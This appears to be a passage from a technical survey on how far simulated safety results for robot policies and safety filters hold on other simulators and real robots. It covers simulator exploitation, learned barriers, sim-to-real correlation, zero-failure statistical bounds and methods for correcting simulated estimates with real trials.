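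In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, policies trained inside some of the rebuilt simulator networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes outside the networks. The networks were accurate on held-out recordings, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall for them to learn from. Even when given the true motion history, they predicted at most 12% of real falls within the next 0.2 seconds.

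The missing data would not have caused such a complete failure if the policies had stayed near the recorded motion. The audit found that the failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a reference policy. Training had moved the policies to states and commands where the simulator's errors made them look better than they were. Penalising the policies for entering uncertain states did not solve the problem by itself.

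This also makes the simulation lemma harder to apply. If researchers estimate the difference between two plants from recordings of an ordinary policy, they measure it only in the states that policy visits. A policy optimised in the simulator may mostly visit other states, where the difference is much larger.

How the simulator's training data were collected matters too. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) compares two ways of collecting data from MuJoCo to train a neural simulator. Each used a million steps, and a new policy then trained only in the resulting simulator. When reward alone guided data collection, the new policy failed to earn a meaningful reward in MuJoCo on three of four tasks. When data were collected to make the simulator robust, the new policy came close to the best possible reward on all four. These results concern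 reward, not safety, but they show that a simulator accurate enough for one policy can still be too inaccurate for the next one trained in it.

A simulator can overestimate a policy's success for reasons other than optimisation bias. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares a simulated robot arm with a real one, and every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When the outcomes of paired trials differed, the policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 cases and only on the real arm in 10. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place, which largely explains the real arm's low success rates on the tasks that used it. An error of this kind inflates the simulated success rate of every policy, including those that never trained in the simulator.

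Simulators can also underestimate a policy's performance. In *DREAM* (2026), policies learned from 100 demonstrations by a person operating the robot remotely, so the simulator had no part in training them. Their success rates were 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than on the real robot, except in one case where the two were equal. A simulator's errors can go either way without selection, but selecting policies in the simulator favours those whose performance it overestimates.

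One way to detect the bias is to compare results across many policies. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a coefficient that measures the correlation between simulated and real performance, and treats a value near zero as a sign that the policies have exploited the simulator. However, simulated values can be inaccurate even when the correlation is high, as the dish-stacking results in *SimFoundry* showed.

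A second simulator can remove the bias if its errors are independent of those in the first and nobody uses its results to choose the policy. In the ten-policy example, the chosen policy would have a cost of 4 or 6 in the second simulator with equal probability, so the second test would expose it half the time.

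## Do safety results from simulation hold on other simulators and on real robots?

To find out how much a change of plant reduces safety, researchers have to test the same policy or filter on both plants, with enough trials on each to tell a real difference from chance. This is easy in simulation, where some studies run thousands of trials. Most safety studies on physical robots show that a policy can work but do not measure how often it fails.

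### A barrier learned on approximate dynamics

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, compared true and learned dynamics on a simulated ground vehicle that has to steer around a round obstacle. The vehicle drives at a constant speed and cannot brake, so it must start turning early enough. The researchers recorded 1,500 drives with random steering commands and learned a barrier function B from the recordings. In simplified form, the learning rule is

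B(x_t) = min{ℓ(x_t), B(x_{t+1})}

where ℓ is the vehicle's distance from the edge of the obstacle, x_t is its state at one step and x_{t+1} is its state at the next. A state therefore gets a low value if the vehicle came close to the obstacle later in the drive. The full method gives more weight to the better outcomes in the recordings, so that a few bad steering commands do not make a state look hopeless.

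This rule doesn't need equations for the vehicle, but the safety filter does. Tayal and colleagues knew the vehicle's exact equations, so they could give the filter either those equations or a neural network fitted to the recordings. They also trained another barrier on the network's predictions.

| What the barrier was learned from | Dynamics in the filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | True | 99.52% |
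| Recordings | Learned | 98.28% |
| Learned dynamics | Learned | 94.64% |

Each figure is an average over 500 episodes, and the vehicle always moved under its true equations. The second row shows the effect of model error, since the filter's equations did not quite fit the plant. The third row adds plant mismatch, because the barrier was trained with a neural network as the plant and evaluated on the true vehicle. The failure rate rises from 0.48% to 1.72% and then to 5.36%. The first increase is only about twice the reported spread of each figure, so chance may account for part of it. The second increase is much larger than the spread.

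Where the error enters matters because the vehicle can correct only one kind of error while it drives. When only the filter uses learned dynamics, the error affects the predicted change in B over the next instant. The filter then reads the vehicle's new position and starts again from the true state. A bounded error of this kind moves the stopping point by a limited amount, as with the trolley on the sloping floor.

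A barrier learned on the wrong dynamics has the wrong values from the start. The vehicle moves at 0.6 units per second and turns at up to 1 radian per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.6 units. The obstacle has a radius of 0.2 units, so a vehicle heading straight for its centre must start its tightest turn at least 0.33 units from the edge. If the learned dynamics overestimate the turning rate by 10%, the barrier classifies the vehicle as safe until it is 0.31 units from the edge, where even its tightest turn clips the obstacle. The vehicle's sensors cannot reveal the error in time because they measure its position, not whether it can still escape.

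Tayal and colleagues give a narrower explanation. A learner that trains on a model can use the model's predictions for steering commands that are missing from the recordings, where those predictions are unreliable. The recorded commands in this experiment were drawn at random from the whole permitted range, so this is less of a concern than it would be with recordings of a careful driver. Small errors that accumulate over successive predictions may be a better explanation, but the experiment does not separate the two. Learning from a model's predictions is also a different calculation from learning from recordings, which may account for some of the loss.

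The researchers also tested the filter with less accurate dynamics networks, which they produced by stopping training early. With about twice the usual prediction error, 97.03% of episodes were safe, and with three times the error, 96.32% were. This supports the main finding, since even the least accurate network did less harm in the filter than learned dynamics did when used to train the barrier.

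Tayal and colleagues also added random noise to the filtered steering commands. With noise of up to 20% of the possible command, the safety rate was still 97.94%, which they take as evidence that the method tolerates inaccurate dynamics. But this noise pushes the vehicle left as often as right, so much of it cancels over many short steps. An unexpected payload or a worn steering joint pushes the same way at every step, so the test is weak evidence that the method tolerates errors of that kind.

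### The filter as part of the plant

Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid with a safety filter, and it climbed stairs without the filter. They also measured the effect of removing a filter in a simpler task, where a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with a safety filter, with a reward for proposing safe actions, with both, and with neither, then tested each in 1,000 random layouts.

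| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter was almost perfect while the filter was running. With the filter off, it did worse than a policy trained with no protection.

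The filter is part of the policy's plant because the effect of each command the policy outputs depends on both the filter and the robot. Removing the filter therefore changes that plant, just as a new payload does.

The robot arm shows why the change can be so large. With the 2 kg load, the forearm horizontal and a speed of 0.8 radians per second, the filter raises any proposed torque below 9.3 newton-metres to 9.3. Proposals of 0, 8 and 9.3 therefore produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so training does not favour 9.3, the only safe one of the three. Without the filter, the margin h falls at 3.6 per second for a proposal of 8 and at 19.6 for a proposal of 0, while the barrier condition allows only 1. When a policy trains without a filter, its bad proposals at least have consequences during training.

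The safety reward restores this lesson. It penalises the policy whenever its proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the penalty is larger when the filter has to make a larger correction. The policy trained with both therefore learned to propose roughly what the filter would have allowed, and lost only 6.3 percentage points without it. (Success means reaching the goal, so these figures combine safety with task performance.)

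Adding a filter to a finished policy also changes the plant. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a learned safety filter for a simulated car. When the policy had trained through the filter, it earned an average reward of 19.2 and never broke the safety constraint. When it had trained without passing its actions through the filter, adding the filter still kept 98.4% of episodes safe, but the average reward was only 9.0 because the policy had not learned to do its task while the filter corrected its actions.

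Yang and colleagues also tested their policies with a random velocity added to the point robot's motion, with a standard deviation of 20% of its maximum speed. Without its filter, the policy trained with both methods succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 92.7% under the original dynamics. With 1,000 layouts per test, chance alone often produces a one-point difference. The policy trained with only the safety reward fell from 91.9% to 87.6%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

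These figures may not describe the same policies on two plants. Yang and colleagues write that they trained with the disturbance, but they also write that they trained four policies and tested twelve combinations, which suggests that they reused the original four. If they did retrain, the small loss shows that the method can learn under noisy dynamics, but it doesn't show that a finished policy tolerates them.

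### Safety on physical robots

Yang and colleagues then tested their method on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It walked around obstacles even when its velocity command would have caused a collision, and climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and concrete stairs outdoors. On indoor stairs with 30 cm risers, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms, but went up and down successfully with the policy trained with them. This is good evidence that the training helped, but the researchers don't report the number of attempts or the success rate for any course. Readers therefore can't compare these runs with the simulated 92.7%, which also came from a much simpler robot.

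Zhang and colleagues used the same model of humanoid for a stricter task. The robot had to keep its whole body out of a zone representing a person. Falling over did not count as a violation, because the constraint protected the person, not the robot. In simulation with the filter, the robot stayed out of the zone in 99.95% of 4,096 walks, or all but two. When it was pushed at the start, the rate was 85.45%, or about 600 violations. Without the filter, the rates were 80.37% with no push and 21.53% with one. Some pushes may have made a violation unavoidable, but the researchers could not calculate which ones.

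On the physical robot, boxes marked the protected zone. The robot kept its balance after a light push, and after a strong push it fell away from the boxes, as it had learned to do in simulation. Zhang and colleagues call these demonstrations qualitative and say they have no safety statistics from hardware.

They also did not measure the effect of noise and delay in the robot's laser scanner. The simulated robot uses exact geometry to calculate its distance from the zone. The physical robot receives a new scan ten times a second but chooses an action fifty times a second, so it uses each scan for about five actions. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, it moves 10 cm between scans. A violation rate of two in 4,096 could easily change under these conditions, even if the robot's body moved exactly as in simulation.

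Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, trained safety filters for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, that had to jump a 25 cm gap. They tested three filters in 1,000 simulated episodes each:

| What the filter protects | Episodes without a safety failure | Episodes in which the robot crossed | Safe crossing and landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
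| Avoiding failure until the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Avoiding failure, crossing and staying safe afterwards | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The first filter has almost the same safety rate as the third, but the robot hardly ever crossed when using the first. A safety rate from simulation is therefore weak evidence of a physical robot's safety unless the simulated and physical robots attempt the dangerous part of the task equally often.

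During the simulated tests, a learned opponent pushed the robot's torso with up to 30 newtons, choosing the place and direction most likely to make it fail. The physical robot crossed the gap and landed safely, but apparently without such an opponent. Oh and colleagues show the jump but don't report the number of attempts. One successful jump is consistent with the simulated success rate of 86.9%, but also with a much lower rate, such as 50%.

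*MAGICS* (2024) describes a physical test with a strong disturbance, in which people tugged at a robot of the same make while it ran a learned safety policy designed to keep it from falling. The robot stayed up for all 25 seconds, although the force peaked above 120 newtons. This result is impressive, but a person may never pull in the direction in which the robot is most vulnerable, whereas a simulated opponent is trained to find it. A single test also gives no failure rate.

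*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a better design for hardware tests. The robot went up and down a staircase 50 times with each policy, at the same commanded speed for every policy. To compare three training methods, the researchers took policies from three training runs per method straight to the robot, and avoided optimisation bias by not using hardware results to select or adjust them. The main outcome was contact between the robot's lower legs and the terrain, because a policy can reach the top of the stairs while repeatedly hitting the steps. The researchers recorded foot scuffs separately because the simulation did not count them as collisions. Including scuffs in the hardware count could have made the physical robot seem less safe merely because the definitions differed.

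Few studies still report paired counts like these. In one of the clearest examples, the humanoid in *RPL* completed its course in all 20 simulated trials and in six of ten physical ones. The AMBER-3M study at least measured its violations in centimetres. The other hardware runs rule out complete failure of transfer, but they cannot show whether a simulated violation rate of 1% becomes 2% or 20% on the robot.

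### What a correlation measures

Researchers could rely on fewer hardware trials if they knew that a simulator's scores predicted real ones. In 2020, Kadian and colleagues introduced a measure of this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the ordinary Pearson correlation between the scores of several policies on the two plants:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

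where xᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value near 1 means that real scores rise in proportion to simulated ones. A value near 0 means that the simulated scores give no guidance. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a low coefficient is a problem even if policies from the simulator do well on the robot, because developers cannot tell which simulated improvements will carry over and have to check most changes on hardware.

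This makes the coefficient useful for choosing between policies, but it isn't enough to support a safety claim. It stays the same if every simulated score is ten times too small or twenty points too high. A single extreme policy can also make it high. A rank correlation avoids this second problem by applying the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

Suppose four policies have the following failure rates on a real robot and in two simulators:

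| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Policy B | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Policy C | 6% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Policy D | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| Correlation with the real robot | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average error | | 11.7 points | 2 points |

Suppose the safety requirement is a failure rate of at most 5%. Simulator 1 ranks the four policies correctly, so a developer who wanted the best one would correctly choose A. But all four meet the requirement in simulation, including D, which fails in 40% of real trials.

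Simulator 2 has a nearly perfect correlation because its results correctly show that D is far worse than the rest, but they reverse the order of the three good policies. A developer who relied on it would choose C, which breaks the requirement, and reject A, which is the safest. The average error of 2 points is as large as the differences that matter here.

A simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting how often any of them fails. To support a claim about a fixed limit on failure rate, researchers need to compare failure rates, not just rankings, for policies near that limit. The dish-stacking results in *SimFoundry* had the same weakness as Simulator 1.

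### Comparing violations as well as task success

Most correlation studies of robot policies measure task success. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measures safety, using a robot arm that does household tasks such as taking a dish from a crowded table without toppling anything, or closing a jar before lifting it. The policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At every simulated step, a program checks whether the arm has broken the task's safety rules. It records violations without stopping the run, so a policy can complete its task unsafely, or fail without breaking a rule.

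The researchers also ran policies on a physical arm and judged the runs by the same rules. The simulated and physical results only partly agreed, but the kinds of safety failure found in simulation also occurred on the real arm.

How closely two plants agree depends partly on the measure. A run counts as a safe success only if it completes the task without breaking a rule. In the main simulated tests, 6% to 21% of successful runs by policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations broke a rule, so the safe success rate was 79% to 94% of the success rate and mostly followed it. Two plants could therefore agree closely on safe success even if the simulator predicted violations badly.

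Violation rates are harder to compare between plants, because each one combines two quantities. Peng and colleagues separate them:

violation rate = share of runs in which the arm touches an object × share of those runs with a violation

A policy breaks no rules in runs where it touches nothing, so a low violation rate may only mean that it rarely touches objects. Before training on the demonstrations, the tested policies appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the runs in which they touched an object. After training, one policy touched objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%, because it touched objects in about twice as many runs. If a policy reaches objects less often on the physical arm than in simulation, its violation rate can be lower on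 the arm even if it handles objects no more safely.

Random variation can also make a good simulator look inaccurate. If the true violation rate in a setting is 20%, an estimate from 30 runs has a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. Suppose the true rates were identical in simulation and reality, and varied between settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation between the two sets of estimates would still be only about 0.3. Success rates usually vary more from task to task, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation less.

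Differences in physics probably matter too. Whether a cup topples or a plate slips depends on friction and exact contact forces, which simulators reproduce poorly, while a policy can often complete its task despite small errors in both. Peng and colleagues also matched the simulated scenes to the physical ones only approximately, so a glass may have stood closer to the arm's path in one than in the other. They conclude that simulation gives useful but imperfect indications of real safety problems. That is reasonable for finding kinds of failure, such as lifting a jar before closing it, but partial agreement does not show that a policy's simulated violation rate will hold on the real arm.

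### Why two simulators can agree and both be wrong

Testing in a second simulator cannot fully make up for the lack of physical trials, because simulators share assumptions. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most simulators treat robots as rigid and leave out the battery. Even independently written physics engines can share both simplifications.

The earlier drained-battery example shows how this can affect safety. With a 2.4 kg load, the robot arm needed more torque than its weakened motor could deliver. Two simulators that assume full torque would both wrongly predict that the arm can stay within its speed limit.

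Two simulators may also share data, because researchers usually give both the same description of the robot, including its masses, dimensions and motor limits. If that description lists the wrong mass for the forearm, both simulations will contain the error, however different their software is.

A little algebra shows what agreement can and cannot reveal. Let p be the real violation rate, s the error that both simulators share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors peculiar to each. Their predictions are

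p₁ = p + s + e₁ and p₂ = p + s + e₂

and the difference between them is e₁ − e₂. The shared error has disappeared. If the simulators predict violation rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, their separate errors are probably similar, but the real rate could still be 8%. Disagreement is more informative, since it proves that at least one simulator is wrong.

Varying the parameters inside one engine has the same limitation. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a physics engine to decide whether a robot may carry out a planned movement. In the simulated example, one arm hands a box to another, and the robot does not know the box's mass or how slippery it is.

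The method first simulates the whole movement with the most likely values. It then picks out the moments when the box comes closest to slipping or a motor comes closest to its limit. For each of the two such moments in the example, it recalculates the forces with all 2,304 combinations of 48 masses and 48 friction coefficients. Recalculating one moment takes much less computation than repeating the whole movement, so the engine can cover many more combinations.

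The safety score is the average share of available grip or motor strength that a movement uses, weighted by how likely each combination of mass and friction is. A movement passes if its score is below 0.75. At the moment of greatest motor load, the score was 0.781, so the movement failed. The researchers then narrowed the assumed range of masses and friction coefficients, as if the robot had tested the box first. The corresponding score fell to 0.367, and the movement passed.

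All 2,304 calculations use the same friction law and the same engine. Johansson and colleagues assume that they know the robot perfectly and that the simulator is already calibrated for everything except the box's mass and friction. If the real box deforms in the gripper and slides in a way the friction law does not describe, every calculation can be wrong in the same direction. They acknowledge that the method gives no absolute guarantee, and they have not tested it on a physical robot.

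Averaging also makes the score a poor basis for a safety decision when the worst cases are the ones that cause harm. If half of the equally likely combinations used all of the motor's strength and the other half used 40% of it, the average would be 0.70. The movement would pass, although the motor would have an even chance of reaching its limit.

Only measurements from the physical robot can expose an error that all the simulators share. Replaying a robot's recorded commands in the simulator, as described earlier, is an easy check. The usual measure is the average squared difference between the real and simulated states, but averaging over a whole recording can hide brief failures that matter for safety. Suppose that in a 1,000-step recording, the simulated box stays within 1 mm of the real one for the first 990 steps. The real box then slips, and the two are an average of 50 mm apart over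 the last ten. The square root of the average squared error is about 5 mm, which looks like ordinary inaccuracy even though the simulator did not reproduce the slip at all. Researchers who want to use the simulator for safety therefore need recordings that include slips, falls and overloaded motors, and need to check those moments separately.

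## How much do simulated runs without a failure prove?

A policy that fails occasionally can still pass a short series of tests. After a series without failures, how often the policy could still fail on the simulated plant depends on the number of independent runs. Researchers can't determine how often it would fail on the real robot just by adding runs, because the simulator may be wrong in the same way every time.

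### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a policy fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

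If a policy fails with probability p in each independent run, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance equals 5% when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. A policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Exact bound | Shortcut 3/n |
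|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because the claim is modest. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from a few clean results that a treatment is harmless.

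If each step of the 20-step walk over stepping stones counts as an independent trial, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9% per step, or about one missed stone every seven steps.

The bound differs from the probability that the next trial will fail. For ten trials without a failure, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on software agents, gives a bound of 25.9%. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the eleventh trial fails is 1/12, or 8.3%. The bound also applies to one trial at a time. A robot that fails on 0.1% of its steps has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps.

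A policy that meets a strict failure-rate target can easily fail the test for it. To show a failure rate of at most 0.1%, a policy has to complete about 3,000 trials without a failure. A policy with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would do this only 22% of the time. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.16%.

If developers change the policy, they cannot count earlier runs without a failure as evidence for the new version, because those runs tested a different policy. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this rule into training. When a simulated run breaks a constraint, their method adds the conditions of that run to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the count of runs without a failure from zero.

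### Why the steps of one walk are not separate trials

The formula requires independent trials, but each step of a walk begins with the posture and speed that the previous step produced. A robot that is walking steadily will probably complete the next step, and one that has just stumbled is more likely to stumble again.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such dependence. Let x be the long-run share of steps that fail and λ the probability that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean steps is

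(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

If λ = x, a failure does not change the chances on the next step, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. As λ rises, failures and successes cluster together. For 20 steps, the model gives these results:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of 20 clean steps if 10% of steps fail | 95% bound after 20 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same as after a success | 12% | 13.9% |
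| 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% |

In the last row, the first step determines the result of the whole walk, so 20,000 steps without a failure would be no more evidence than 20. The original formula gives the same 95% bound for n = 1. A researcher who counts the walk as one trial can therefore rule out only policies that fail in more than 95% of walks, which is almost no evidence of safety.

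The stepping-stone case is probably somewhere between these extremes, because each step brings a new random spacing, but Choi and colleagues did not measure the dependence between steps. Researchers can avoid guessing by simulating many walks and counting each walk as one trial. Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when the system and its surroundings are reset between tests, and a simulator can reset both exactly.

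Separate runs are not always independent. Suppose researchers test the robot arm with 100 randomly chosen loads and run it 30 times with each. If the load alone determines whether the arm exceeds its speed limit, the 3,000 runs count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao also examine what happens when an assessor is unsure whether tests are independent. Their example is the protection system of a nuclear power station, with a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands. If the tests were independent, about 46,000 failure-free tests would give 99% confidence that the system meets the target. If the assessor sees a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated, the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt rises at first, but then falls towards zero as more failure-free tests accumulate.

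The fall occurs because even a very reliable system becomes less likely to produce a clean record as the number of independent tests grows, while an unreliable system can produce a clean record of any length if the tests are perfectly correlated. A long enough clean record therefore fits an unreliable system with correlated tests better than a reliable system with independent ones. Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen in practice if the tests are too easy, as in a simulator that leaves out the battery, or if the method of checking results misses failures.

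### Sampling error and plant mismatch

A simulated failure rate can differ from the real one for two separate reasons. Sampling error arises because researchers run the simulator a limited number of times. Plant mismatch makes the simulator's own failure rate, which an unlimited number of runs would reveal, differ from that of the robot. If the two rates differ by at most g, then after n clean simulated runs, with 95% confidence,

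real failure rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) + g

Suppose g is 5 percentage points:

| Clean simulated runs | Bound for the simulator | Bound for the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Beyond 3,000 runs, more simulation hardly improves the bound on the real robot's failure rate. Running 59 trials on the real robot without a failure gives an upper bound just under 5% at 95% confidence, with no assumption about the simulator.

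The simulated runs contain no information about g. A designer could in principle calculate g from the simulation lemma, but the resulting limit is usually too loose for this purpose. Anyone who reports 3,000 failure-free runs without mentioning g is in effect assuming that g is zero.

Curcio and colleagues required 99% confidence that a policy would break a constraint, or fall short of a minimum reward, in at most 1% of simulated runs. By the same formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, this takes 459 runs without a failure. They trained quadrotor policies in stages and certified each stage for a larger set of starting states than the last.

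The policies from the first stage passed in their own simulator. In a second simulator, from the drone's manufacturer, neither could complete a flight between waypoints, and one crashed. The policies from the final stage completed the flight in the second simulator and on the physical drone, even in the wind from a powerful fan.

Plant mismatch may not be the only cause of the early failures. The final set of starting states was 224 times larger by volume than the initial one, so the flight may have taken the first-stage policies into states their certificate did not cover. In either case, the certificate was correct for the simulator and starting states it described, but it did not apply to the flight.

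Designers can measure the mismatch on the robot and add it to the simulator. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. Their model treats each robot as a point that drives forwards and turns. They put the robot in N randomly sampled situations, gave it a command in each, and measured how far it ended up from the model's prediction a moment later. The largest distance is their estimate of the mismatch.

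Researchers can use the zero-failure formula to judge how far to trust this estimate. None of the N sampled errors exceeds the largest one, so the samples count as N trials without a failure. With 300 samples, researchers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of new situations from the same distribution would produce a larger error.

Akella and colleagues then tested their controllers in many simulated runs, adding a random disturbance of up to this size at every step. Controllers that passed also steered the physical robots around obstacles without further tuning.

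This approach handles the two errors separately: hardware measurements determine the size of the disturbance, and simulated runs reduce the sampling error. But it has two weaknesses. First, the 1% applies to a single step. If the steps were independent, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of including a larger error. Second, the simulated disturbances are random, so they partly cancel out, like the steering noise in Tayal and colleagues' tests.

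### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Researchers who can run the policy on the real robot a few times can use those runs to correct the simulated failure rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements.

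They run n trials on the real robot and reproduce each one in the simulator, with the same object in the same position. They also run N further trials in the simulator alone. If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

(average of f over the N extra trials) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

For example, suppose a policy fails in 4% of 1,000 extra simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it fails six times on the robot (12%) and three times in the simulator (6%). The estimated real failure rate is 4% + (12% − 6%) = 10%.

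The real trials alone give an estimate of 12%. The combined estimate is lower because the policy failed more often in the paired simulations than in the extra ones, which suggests that the 50 paired conditions were harder than average. If the simulator overstated the failure rate by 20 points everywhere, both simulated averages would rise by 20 points and the estimate would stay at 10%. The method is therefore unbiased even with a poor simulator, as long as the paired and extra trials sample the same range of conditions.

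How much the simulator helps depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the robot. If its three paired failures are among the robot's six, the standard error of the estimate is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the real trials alone. If they occur in three other conditions, the standard error is 6.0 points, and ignoring the simulator would have been better. The 50 pairs set a limit below which more simulated trials cannot reduce the error. In the first case, that limit is also about 3.4 points.

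Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They made a digital model of each object from a photograph and took more than 2,000 digital objects from an existing collection for the extra simulations. The arm scored 1 for completing the whole task and got partial credit for less, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

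One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single toy tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose vision-language-action model further trained on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials plus extra simulations, up to 700 for the tomato policy and about 2,100 for π₀.

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
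|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The saving is the share of extra real trials that researchers would otherwise need to get an equally narrow confidence interval. For the tomato policy, the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. This reduction is useful but modest, and only real trials can remove the uncertainty that remains.

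The last row matters most for safety. Without the hardest starting position, π₀ scored an average of 0.98 out of 1 on the real arm, so its real scores hardly varied and the simulator mostly added noise. The scores of a policy that is nearly safe enough to use would also hardly vary, because it rarely fails. The simulator could help only by predicting those rare failures, which is hard to do.

The method requires the real and extra objects to come from one common collection, and Badithela and colleagues also acknowledge that theirs did not. In the test with four positions, π₀ scored 0.82 in simulation on models of the real objects but 0.77 on the extra ones. If this difference reflects the choice of objects and not chance, it lowers the estimate by about 0.05 for a reason unrelated to the robot. Other researchers use the same estimator in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) for delicate manipulation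 tasks, with simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones.

### Testing a new policy before it runs on the robot

Paired trials require running the new policy on the real robot, which may be too dangerous. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with Dejavu, their method for evaluating a new policy from recordings of an older, safe one.

The developer first trains a candidate policy in the simulator, starting from the robot's current policy. Training penalises the candidate for straying far from the current policy. The developer then freezes the candidate so the recordings cannot influence it.

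Next, the robot records its ordinary work under the current policy, and Dejavu reweights the recorded costs. Suppose the robot arm's current policy chooses a torque of 8 newton-metres 20% of the time and 10 newton-metres otherwise. Each use of 8 has a cost of 1, and each use of 10 has a cost of 0. The candidate policy chooses 8 10% of the time, so each recorded use of 8 gets a weight of 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. In 100 recordings with 20 uses of 8, the weighted average cost is 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.1, which is the candidate's expected cost.

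Over a longer recording, the weights multiply. If w_t is the product of these ratios up to step t, the weighted cost of one recording is

X = w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + …

This calculation doesn't require a model of the plant. The probability of a recording depends on the policy's choices and the plant's responses, but the plant is the same for both policies, so its contribution cancels out of the ratio.

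Dejavu then calculates an upper bound on the average of X. An ordinary 95% bound holds only if the developer fixes the number of recordings in advance. A developer who instead checks after every recording and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Dejavu's bound accounts for this repeated checking by treating the test as a series of bets.

Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value, and suppose that someone proposes m as the average of Y. Dejavu starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the recordings will come out below m. After each one, it multiplies the capital by

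1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m or higher, the capital cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Once it does reach 20, Dejavu can therefore reject m, whenever that happens. The upper bound is the smallest m beyond which it has rejected every value.

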